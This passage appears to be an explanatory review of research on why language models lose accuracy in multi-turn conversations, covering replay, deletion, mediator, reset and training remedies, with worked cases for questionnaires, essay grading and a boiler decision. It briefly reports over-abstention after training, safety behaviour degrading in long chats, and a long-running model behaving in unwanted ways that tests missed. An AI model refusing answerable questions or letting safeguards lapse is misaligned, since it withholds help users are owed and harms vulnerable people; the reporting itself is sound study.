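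They illustrate the difference with ten instructions, of which a model solves nine every time, for an average of 90%. Suppose the average falls to 60% in conversation. The model might fail three more instructions every time, which would be a pure loss of aptitude. Or it might still solve all nine in some runs but fail them in others, which would be a pure loss of reliability. The actual results were closer to the second case, so most of the tasks had not become too hard for the models.

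The rise in unreliability, however, is part of the same fault as the lower scores. When answers are either right or wrong, unreliability is high whenever a model succeeds in some runs and fails in others. A model whose success rate on every instruction dropped from 95% to 60% would become much more unreliable by this measure, whatever caused the drop.

Reducing the randomness in the models' output did not make them reliable in conversations. At the lowest setting, unreliability fell to 2.8 points for GPT-4o and 6.8 for GPT-4o-mini when the models received the whole instruction at once, but it stayed at around 30 in conversations. Even at that setting, models don't always produce identical text, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

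Some evidence suggests that models rely too much on their early attempts. On four of the tasks, a model's last attempt in a conversation tended to be 20% to 300% longer than its answer to a single message, as if it had kept adding to its old answer instead of starting again. On the maths and Python tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. But the procedure may have produced some of this gap, because a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so a successful first attempt always came in the last turn.

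Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to make the models much less reliable, and splitting it further had little additional effect. These instructions were unusually complex, though, so splitting simpler ones in two might not cause such a large loss of reliability.

### Newer models

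The study's 15 models are now old. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) explained why the study had won an award at a leading machine learning conference. They mentioned concerns about the models' age but judged the conclusions still relevant.

Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. The models improved most on Python tasks, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

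Other 2026 studies also found losses on different tasks. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question of a conversation and 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop is weak evidence about the effect of conversation history. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss both when models answered from memory and when software looked up documents for them. In the second case, the loss is partly because the software finds different documents when a question is given in pieces.

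### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

None of these comparisons shows that the model's own replies cause the loss, because the whole instruction and the conversation differ in several ways at once. A study from September 2026 changed only the replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used 627 instructions from Laban's six tasks and five models. They scored only the last answer in each conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and first measured how much each model lost when the instruction came in pieces:

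| Model | Score with whole instruction minus score in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score dropped the least in conversation. Both models dropped less than GPT-4o, though even Luna lost nearly 14 points out of 100.

Li and colleagues then replaced every reply except the last in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write its last reply again. This procedure is called *neutralisation*. If the earlier replies caused most of the loss, replacing them should bring the score close to what the model achieves with the whole instruction.

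Across 2,973 conversations, neutralisation raised the average score only from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041). That is roughly a seventh of the average gap in the table, which is about .186.

The effect varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by .223 on calls to software tools but fell by .133 on Python functions. Scores on database queries rose by .036, which could be chance, and scores on the other three tasks changed less. Neutralisation could plausibly hurt on programming because the earlier replies contain code that the model can correct or extend.

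DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 on average, while the other four models gained. The overall gain of .027 gives every model equal weight, so those four must have gained an average of about .07, and the overall figure does not describe a typical model.

Neutralisation also makes the conversation much shorter, which might help by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On the 264 conversations in this test, a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by .069 and the long version raised them by .068. Shorter text is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit, although the confidence interval for the difference runs from −.039 to .035, so length could still have a modest effect. (Both gains are larger than .027 because the 264 conversations are a different sample from the 2,973.)

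### Why .027 is not the whole cost of history

The average combines large gains with large losses. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, neutralisation turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It changed the result in 498 of 1,924 conversations, or 26%, but the net gain was only 108 successes, or less than 6%. Some of these results would have changed anyway, because the models' output varies a little between runs. Replaying the conversations with the original replies would show how many.

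Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" removes their correct intermediate results and sensible questions along with their wrong guesses. The .027 is the difference between using the model's actual replies and using these empty ones. The gain from replacing bad replies with good ones could be much larger.

The placeholder may itself cause failures, because a model that sees five earlier replies of "Acknowledged" may write "Acknowledged" again, especially if the user's last message only adds a detail, such as the melting snowballs, without asking a question. These failures would hide some of the benefit of removing the original replies. Counting the new final replies that consist only of "Acknowledged" would test this conjecture.

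Neutralisation also misses any effect that the model's replies have through the user's messages. The simulated user saw each reply before choosing the next piece, so if a confusing reply led to a less helpful message, the replay still contains that message. A person might have reacted more strongly, for example by spending three turns arguing about a wrong guess. Because the user's messages are still in pieces, the .027 also doesn't measure how much splitting them up lowers accuracy.

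### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also looked for the replies that mattered most. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the whole instruction. They replaced each earlier reply separately with "Acknowledged", had the model write all its later replies again, and compared the new final answer with the old one. This gave 1,440 usable results.

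In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), replacing at least one reply improved the final answer. Several replacements helped in most of those 151, so the problem was usually not confined to one turn. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% hurt. Replies close to the end mattered no more than earlier ones. Li and colleagues also found that helpful replacements in Qwen3-14B changed the model's later internal states slightly more than replacements that made no difference, but none of their internal measurements predicted the helpful ones on every task they examined.

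The true share of failures that one replacement can fix is probably below 63.7%, because some of the improvements may be luck. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, so if every replay had a 15% chance of turning out better by luck alone, about 63% of conversations would have at least one improvement. On the right-or-wrong tasks, all the selected conversations had also failed already, so they could not get any worse. To check for luck, Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more. In 43 of them, the replacement had the same kind of effect (helping, hurting or making no difference) in all three runs, so many of the large effects are real.

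### Keeping only the user's messages

Şenol (November 2026) found that the replies had a much larger effect in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. He deleted the model's replies instead of replacing them with a placeholder. He used 48 of Laban's maths problems, having first excluded any that seemed to change meaning when split, and fixed his method of analysis before collecting data. Each model answered every problem twice from the same user messages, once with its own earlier replies between them and once without.

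| Model | Solved with its replies | Solved without them | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 16 | 2 |

In 34 of the 144 pairs of model and problem, the model succeeded only when its earlier replies were left out, and in 5 it succeeded only when they were included. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama-4 Scout.

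In Mistral-7B, much of the harm seems to come from the model repeating its earlier replies. Şenol required every reply to end with either a final answer or a line saying that the model needed more information. When Mistral-7B could see its own replies, it tended to keep asking for more information even after it had received all of it. Ordinary conversations don't require such a line, so they may produce this failure less often.

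Şenol points out that deleting the replies also shortens the text and changes the position of the messages. Without replies between them, the user's messages read much like a single long message, which is close to a block prompt. His result therefore estimates how much accuracy drops when the replies are kept, not how much of that drop their content causes.

On maths problems from the same collection, Li and colleagues found little average change when they replaced the replies with a placeholder, while deleting them raised Şenol's success rates by 10 to 29 percentage points. The placeholder may be hiding some of the benefit, as suggested above, or the results may differ because Şenol's models are older or smaller. Testing both methods on the same models would show which explanation is right.

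Şenol also tested much longer conversations, of 100 turns each, in which models had to track, for example, a budget or the stock in several warehouses. At each turn, the user reported changes and asked a question, such as how many crates a warehouse now held. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered about 60% of the questions correctly in the first five turns and only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell even when the questions did not get harder.

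When Şenol replaced the whole transcript with a correct summary of the current figures, the models got 65% to 71% right over turns 21 to 100. This comparison doesn't show that their earlier replies caused the collapse in accuracy, because the summary also removed the user's earlier messages and left the model with much less to keep track of. Stronger models might cope much better. Şenol could not use Gemma 4 31B because even his hardest questions were too easy for it.

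GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the conversation, but a user would have found the drop hard to notice, because a model that no longer tracks the stock correctly can still give consistent, fluent answers about it. When Şenol sampled several replies to the same question, their wording became slightly more alike as the conversation went on.

### Whether the user was simply unclear

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the failure on the communication between the user and the model. They divide the task into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

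P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might want. Suppose a model correctly identifies what only 60% of its users want, and completes 90% of tasks correctly when it does. If it never succeeds otherwise, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, even though it is no worse at the tasks themselves.

On this view, models guess early because developers train them to be helpful and users dislike being asked too many questions, so the guess itself isn't a mistake. The problem arises when the user adds a detail without rejecting the guess, and the model treats this as approval. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve this, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information to determine what the particular user means.

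Liu and colleagues' solution is a second model, the *mediator*, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the first model to answer. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. They tested the mediator on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, and averaged the results over five runs.

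| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2 with the whole instruction, the paper gives an average of 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss in all three models, a much larger improvement than neutralisation achieved, which suggests that a clear request matters a great deal.

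The theoretical argument is less convincing. By the end of one of these conversations, the user has normally revealed every piece, and models do almost as well with all the pieces in one message as with the original instruction, so the conversation contains the information they need. The mediator's success confirms this, since it has only the conversation and a few general rules to work from. Liu and colleagues also argue that the problem can't lie in model capacity because all of Laban's models lose about the same share of their score, which they put at roughly 60%. But in Laban's results, the models kept an average of 61% of their score.

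It is also unclear why the mediator works. One of its rules is to collect the details the user provided and ignore the AI's responses, so the model that does the task receives a fresh request without its own earlier attempts. The mediator therefore both clarifies the request and removes the history, and either change could produce the improvement.

One of Laban and colleagues' experiments helps to separate these two changes. After an ordinary conversation in pieces, the user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, repeated every piece in a final message and asked it to try again. The request was now complete, but the model's earlier attempts were still in the history. These are the average scores on the same four tasks:

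| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Repeating the pieces recovered about half of the loss. This supports Liu and colleagues' explanation, because a clearer request helped even with the history in place. But a gap of 14 to 18 points remained even when the request was completely clear, so their explanation can't be complete. The model was also told that its earlier answers were wrong, which may have affected it, so the earlier attempts might not account for all of the remaining gap.

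Şenol tested the opposite combination, keeping the request in pieces but removing the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 of 48 problems, or 90%. In Laban and colleagues' study, it scored 88% on maths with all the pieces in one message. The studies used different selections of problems and prompts, but the similar results suggest that splitting up the request did little by itself to reduce accuracy on these maths problems.

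The replay study also counts against unclear intent as the only cause. Li and colleagues left the user's messages unchanged, yet replacing the model's replies raised scores on calls to software tools by .223. Liu and colleagues could answer that the original replies made the user's messages unclear. If the model has already guessed that Jay needs three hours, "2 melt every 15 minutes" might look like a comment on that answer rather than just another fact. On this reading, the two explanations describe the same failure, in which a wrong guess about the user's intent enters the history and affects how the model reads everything that follows.

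A direct test would give the model the mediator's rewritten request both in a new conversation and at the end of the old one. If the scores were the same, the improvement would have come from the clearer request. If the model scored higher in the new conversation, the difference would measure how much the old history hurt its accuracy.

### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged, mainly in connection with safety, that long conversations can make its models less reliable. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, quoted in the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after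 many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

The statement doesn't say how often this happens, or whether the model's earlier replies or the user's messages cause it.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates for cases where signs of risk appear gradually over a conversation. The history helps in these cases because a message that seems harmless alone may be worrying when read after earlier ones. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. This kind of improvement requires the model to use earlier parts of the conversation.

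By July 2026, OpenAI was also reporting problems with models that work alone for very long periods. It said one such model, which had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture two months earlier, had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what it had observed, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring.

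## Ways to reduce the effect and what they cost

Users can limit carry-over by changing how they ask questions or by editing the conversation history, and developers can train a model to depend less on its earlier replies. Armstrong's edit to a model's internal states is another option, but he advises testing it before using it in a product. Every remedy can also remove something useful, so the choice depends on whether the later answer should take the earlier ones into account.

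### New conversations and different orders

If each question gets its own single-turn prompt, no earlier reply can affect the answer. Temkit recommends this for judging separate items. It can also be faster than one long conversation. In the questionnaire test by Kreutner and colleagues, the full run with Llama-3.3-70B took about 3 hours and 20 minutes with separate prompts, just over a third of the time it took in sequence. The main drawback is that the model also loses earlier context it needs, such as an agreed definition or a grading rule. When models simulated survey respondents, their answers also usually matched those of real groups less closely with separate prompts.

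If the questions have to share a conversation, a researcher can ask them in one order, then in reverse, and average the answers. If each of *n* items shifts every later answer by the same amount *c*, the answer to item *i* shifts by (*i* − 1)*c* in one order and (*n* − *i*)*c* in the other. The average shift is (*n* − 1)*c*/2 for every item, so it doesn't depend on position. In AMEL, the shift hardly grew after five turns, in which case averaging the two orders would even out the shift for all but the first and last few items.

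Averaging makes comparisons between items fairer, but a shift common to all of them remains, so it does not recover the answers the model would give to each question alone. It also doubles the cost.

For teams that must grade many items together, Temkit suggests mixing items likely to get a Yes with items likely to get a No. But in his own results, a balanced history changed judgments about as much as a mostly-No one, which limits how much mixing can help. He also suggests correcting the answers with the B-score, but calculating it requires answers from separate conversations, so this saves money only if a correction worked out on a sample also holds for the other items.

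### Removing or shortening earlier replies

Chat software can send the model a shorter history, though later messages often depend on earlier ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested shorter histories in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered each message after the first, both with the full history and with shorter versions. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

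| What the model received with the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's earlier messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the previous message and reply | Often about the same |
| The user's earlier messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Somewhat worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries and the single exchange each used roughly an eighth of the context. They worked partly because 36.4% of the messages after the first were new requests that made sense alone. Summaries also made the typical answer about a quarter shorter, because models given their full earlier replies tended to repeat them. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data-mapping method, and later asked for t-SNE instead. With the old code in the history, the model carried over a UMAP setting that caused a bug.

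An AI judge found this kind of carry-over in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. Huang and colleagues retested 96 of these cases with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all of them. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the test was biased towards that conclusion because the model couldn't carry over code that had been removed. Some of the errors might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the original history.

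The replies in the main test came from the users' original chats, so most were written by a different model from the one being tested. When the history contained the tested model's own replies, removing them improved answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but lowered the quality of answers from Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. Quality fell most on follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the second reference in a list doesn't work, which the model can't address without seeing the list.

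Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the model's earlier replies in the context. For GPT-5.2, this preserved more than 99% of the performance achieved with the full history while using 87% of the tokens. The saving is modest, and the classifier was not very good at predicting when the replies would help.

The replay study by Li and colleagues also supports selective removal. Replacing all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" fixed 50.9% of failures but spoiled 14.7% of successes. At those rates, the replacement helps overall only if the model would otherwise fail on a share *f* of tasks for which

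0.509*f* > 0.147(1 − *f*)

or more than about 22% of them. The threshold will differ between models and tasks, but it shows why a remedy that helps a struggling model can harm a reliable one.

Summaries are probably a poor remedy for shifts in opinion. A summary such as "The assistant agreed that chess is a sport" preserves the answer whose influence the user may want to remove. In Armstrong's experiments, a one-word answer was enough to affect the next one. Huang and colleagues did not test whether summaries reduce shifts in opinion.

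### Clearing the history of an agent

Agents, which are models that act over many steps in a game or on a website, build up long histories quickly. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), Wan, Cao and colleagues argue that agents fail partly because they imitate their own earlier steps. Their remedy, *clipping*, lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then cuts it to the latest one. They compared it with keeping everything, keeping the latest six rounds, and clipping with a summary of the deleted part. These are average scores across eight environments, including mazes and a simulated web shop:

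| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Clipped | Clipped, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Keeping everything gave the lowest average for all three models, and the summaries did not improve on clipping alone. Clipping also takes less computation than always keeping the latest six rounds, because the start of the text stays the same for several turns and the software can reuse earlier work. This made processing the input two to seven times as fast.

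Clipping raised average scores but lowered some individual ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on simulated household tasks with the full history but 54.5 with clipping, perhaps because it lost early information that it needed later. Clipping deletes the environment's feedback along with the agent's own steps, so the gains don't show that imitation was the only problem.

Summaries can introduce errors of their own. On hard web-research questions, agents that kept only a summary when the system cleared their history answered before running out of steps 63.7% of the time, and those answers scored 37.4 on average. Without the summary, agents answered 29.3% of the time and averaged 56.0. Wan and colleagues suspect that mistakes in the summaries misled the agents. But the agents with summaries answered more questions, presumably including harder ones, which could explain some of the drop in average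 score. Their overall score was slightly higher (27.7 versus 25.0).

### Resetting when the model becomes less certain

Instead of clearing the history on a schedule, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, reset the conversation when the model's uncertainty jumps. They measure uncertainty as *entropy*, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

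entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The method averages this measure over the tokens in each reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages up to that point as one request and answers it in a new conversation. The chat then continues from that answer.

On five of Laban's six tasks, GPT-4o averaged 51.4 when the instruction was split across several messages, 75.6 when ERGO was added, and 79.2 when all the pieces came in one message. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the split-instruction average to only 57.4.

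The resets probably explain only part of the 24-point gain. GPT-4o had about one reset for every 51 pieces, and an instruction had about six pieces, so roughly one conversation in eight or nine included a reset. Unless resets were much more common than average on some tasks, they could have added at most about 12 points. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from Laban's study instead of measuring them, so other differences between the two set-ups may explain the rest.

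The comparison of ERGO with resets at fixed intervals is more informative, though it used only Llama-3.1-8B and 50 questions per task. On calls to software tools, ERGO gained 12.5 points and the fixed resets gained 8.5, even though ERGO used fewer resets. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points and the fixed resets gained 26, but ERGO used more than twice as many resets.

Each reset requires two extra passes through the model. The system also needs token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface gave the researchers for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The rewritten request includes only what the user said, so a reset can discard working code or an agreed plan from the model's replies.

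### Training a model to depend less on its replies

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained a model to answer in the same way however the information arrives. They used two copies of the model. One received a maths problem in pieces, with its own earlier replies in between, and wrote a final answer. The other, which stayed unchanged, received the whole problem in one message and calculated how likely it would have been to choose each token of that answer. Training then adjusted the first copy to reduce the difference between their probabilities, averaged over the answer:

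difference at each token = Σ *p*(pieces) × log[ *p*(pieces) / *p*(whole) ]

The sum covers every possible next token, and it is zero when the two copies agree. Lin and colleagues applied this only to the final answer, because earlier replies shouldn't depend on information the user hasn't given yet. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, whole problem | 90.2 | 90.2 |
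| Maths, in pieces | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Six kinds of task, in pieces | 41.7 | 55.1 |
| Maths, whole problem plus a wrong solution in the model's earlier turn | 33.0 | 89.3 |

The training used only maths, but it also improved the other five kinds of task. Ordinary training on example answers to the same conversations raised the six-task average to 49.3, so more than half of the gain did not require the new method. A "reset-then-answer" prompt, which needs no training, raised the score on maths in pieces to 72.8, so it is sensible to try first.

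A model trained this way might ignore its earlier replies even when it needs them. Lin and colleagues tested one narrow case in which the final answer required information from an earlier reply, and accuracy stayed at 82.5%. They leave open whether the model uses helpful replies properly in natural conversations. The method also can't correct mistakes the model makes when it sees the whole problem.

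A different kind of training is meant to keep bad guesses out of the conversation history. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for a correct final answer when it had every piece of a problem, and for abstaining when they had withheld some. Training began with whole problems, then used problems split into two pieces, then three, up to five. It moved to the next stage only when the model's average reward reached 80% of its level on whole problems.

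Before training, Qwen3-8B's score with the instruction in pieces was 62.6% of its score with all the pieces together. Training raised this ratio to 75.1%. The model also recognised when it lacked information 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Li, Chen and colleagues had withheld information in a tenth of the training conversations. When they raised that share to half for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it recognised missing information 92.8% of the time, but its ratio fell from 58.8% before training to 27.4%. It had apparently learned to abstain from questions it could have answered.

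Wan and colleagues trained agents to prefer the step they would take after a short history over the one they would take after a long history. The training did not require correct answers. It raised Qwen3-8B's score with clipping from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

The trained models in these three studies have at most 8 billion parameters. Training also requires access to a model's parameters, which most users don't have. It may reduce the foot-in-the-door pattern, in which agreeing with one opinion statement makes a model more likely to agree with the next, but none of the studies measured that pattern.

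### Case 1: a 40-item questionnaire

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's own views on 40 statements. She should ask about each in a new conversation, perhaps ten times, and swap the order of the answer options in half of the runs. If the instructions take 200 tokens and each statement with its answer takes 50, one run costs about 10,000 input tokens. A sequential run costs about

40 × 200 + 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 49,000

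because the model rereads everything at each turn. A block costs only about 2,200 tokens, but the items can then affect one another.

If the model is standing in for human respondents, she should instead try all three formats with the model simulating people whose real answers she has, and choose the format that best matches those answers.

To see what the separate conversations changed, she could also run the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, and repeat this ten times with a new random order each time. If the answers were independent, the average agreement rate over 400 answers would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so a general rise of 10 points would be easy to see. Answers in the same conversation aren't independent, so she should estimate the error for these runs from how much the ten conversation averages vary. Ten answers are too few to measure a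 shift on a single statement, because the standard error of the difference can reach 22 points.

Her report should give the model version, system prompt, format, and number of runs and refusals. It should also give the results for each statement in both formats, because an overall average could hide shifts in opposite directions. Existing studies support the separate parts of this procedure, but none has tested the whole procedure.

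### Case 2: 500 items to grade

A team grading 500 short essays should use a new conversation for each, with the full marking instructions every time. Temkit notes that companies often put many items in one conversation to save tokens, but this can cost more. With 1,500 tokens of instructions and 500 per essay, separate conversations use 1 million input tokens, while one conversation with an essay per turn uses more than 63 million. Even a 90% discount on the text resent each turn would leave the equivalent of over 6 million. Putting ten essays in each message is cheaper, at 325,000 tokens, but essays graded together can affect one another's grades.

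In a new conversation, the model also loses any rule it made up while grading, such as deducting two marks for a missing bibliography. The team could grade 50 essays first, add the rules that come up to the instructions, and then grade all 500 from the start. This suggestion comes from the need for a common standard, and no study here has tested it.

If the budget requires blocks, the team should first measure how they affect the grades. It could grade 100 essays twice with each essay in its own conversation, and twice in blocks, with a different random order each time. Suppose the pass-or-fail result differs for 4% of essays between the two separate runs and for 11% between the two block runs. The difference of 7 percentage points is an estimate of the instability the blocks add. The sample should include many borderline essays, since conversation histories shifted uncertain judgments most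 in AMEL.

A stable grade can still be wrong, so teachers should mark some of the same essays without seeing the model's grades. But people may disagree about what counts as borderline. When five people sorted Temkit's 63 test items into clearly good, clearly bad and borderline, all five agreed on only 41% of them.

The team should report the grading format, both rates of disagreement, the agreement with teachers, and how many replies its software could not read as a grade. Excluding unreadable replies can make the result much less certain. Temkit excluded about 7% of replies for this reason, and his average standardised effect of 0.17 could have been anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.32, depending on what those replies would have been.

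### Case 3: a second answer late in a long chat

Suppose a homeowner has complained about his old boiler throughout a 60-message chat, and the model has recommended replacing it three times. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same chat is a poor test of that advice, because the question itself can lead the model to change its answer. He should open a new chat with any memory of past chats turned off. He can then give the boiler's age, the repair and replacement quotes, and his plan to sell the house in three years, and ask which option is better. He should leave out his preference and the earlier recommendation.

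A user who starts a new chat can have the old one help list the facts, but should delete any advice and check the list, since the model may have picked facts that support its recommendation. If the user and the model have agreed that "cost" includes fuel as well as the purchase price, the user should keep that definition in the new chat.

He could repeat the question in three new chats and change the order of the two options in one of them. If the model recommends a repair in all three, the long chat may have swayed it, or the new description may lack something important. To find out, he can ask the model in the long chat which facts favour replacement, then add any missing ones to a new chat. If the model then also recommends replacement there, the missing facts probably explain the difference. If it still recommends a repair, the long chat is more likely to have swayed it. This test follows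 from the experiments on conversation history, but nobody seems to have tried it on real decisions.

If he discusses the decision with his family, he should show them both recommendations and the facts behind each. Three matching answers from one model are weaker evidence than three independent opinions, because the model can make the same mistake each time. A heating engineer who hasn't seen any of the chats would be a better check.
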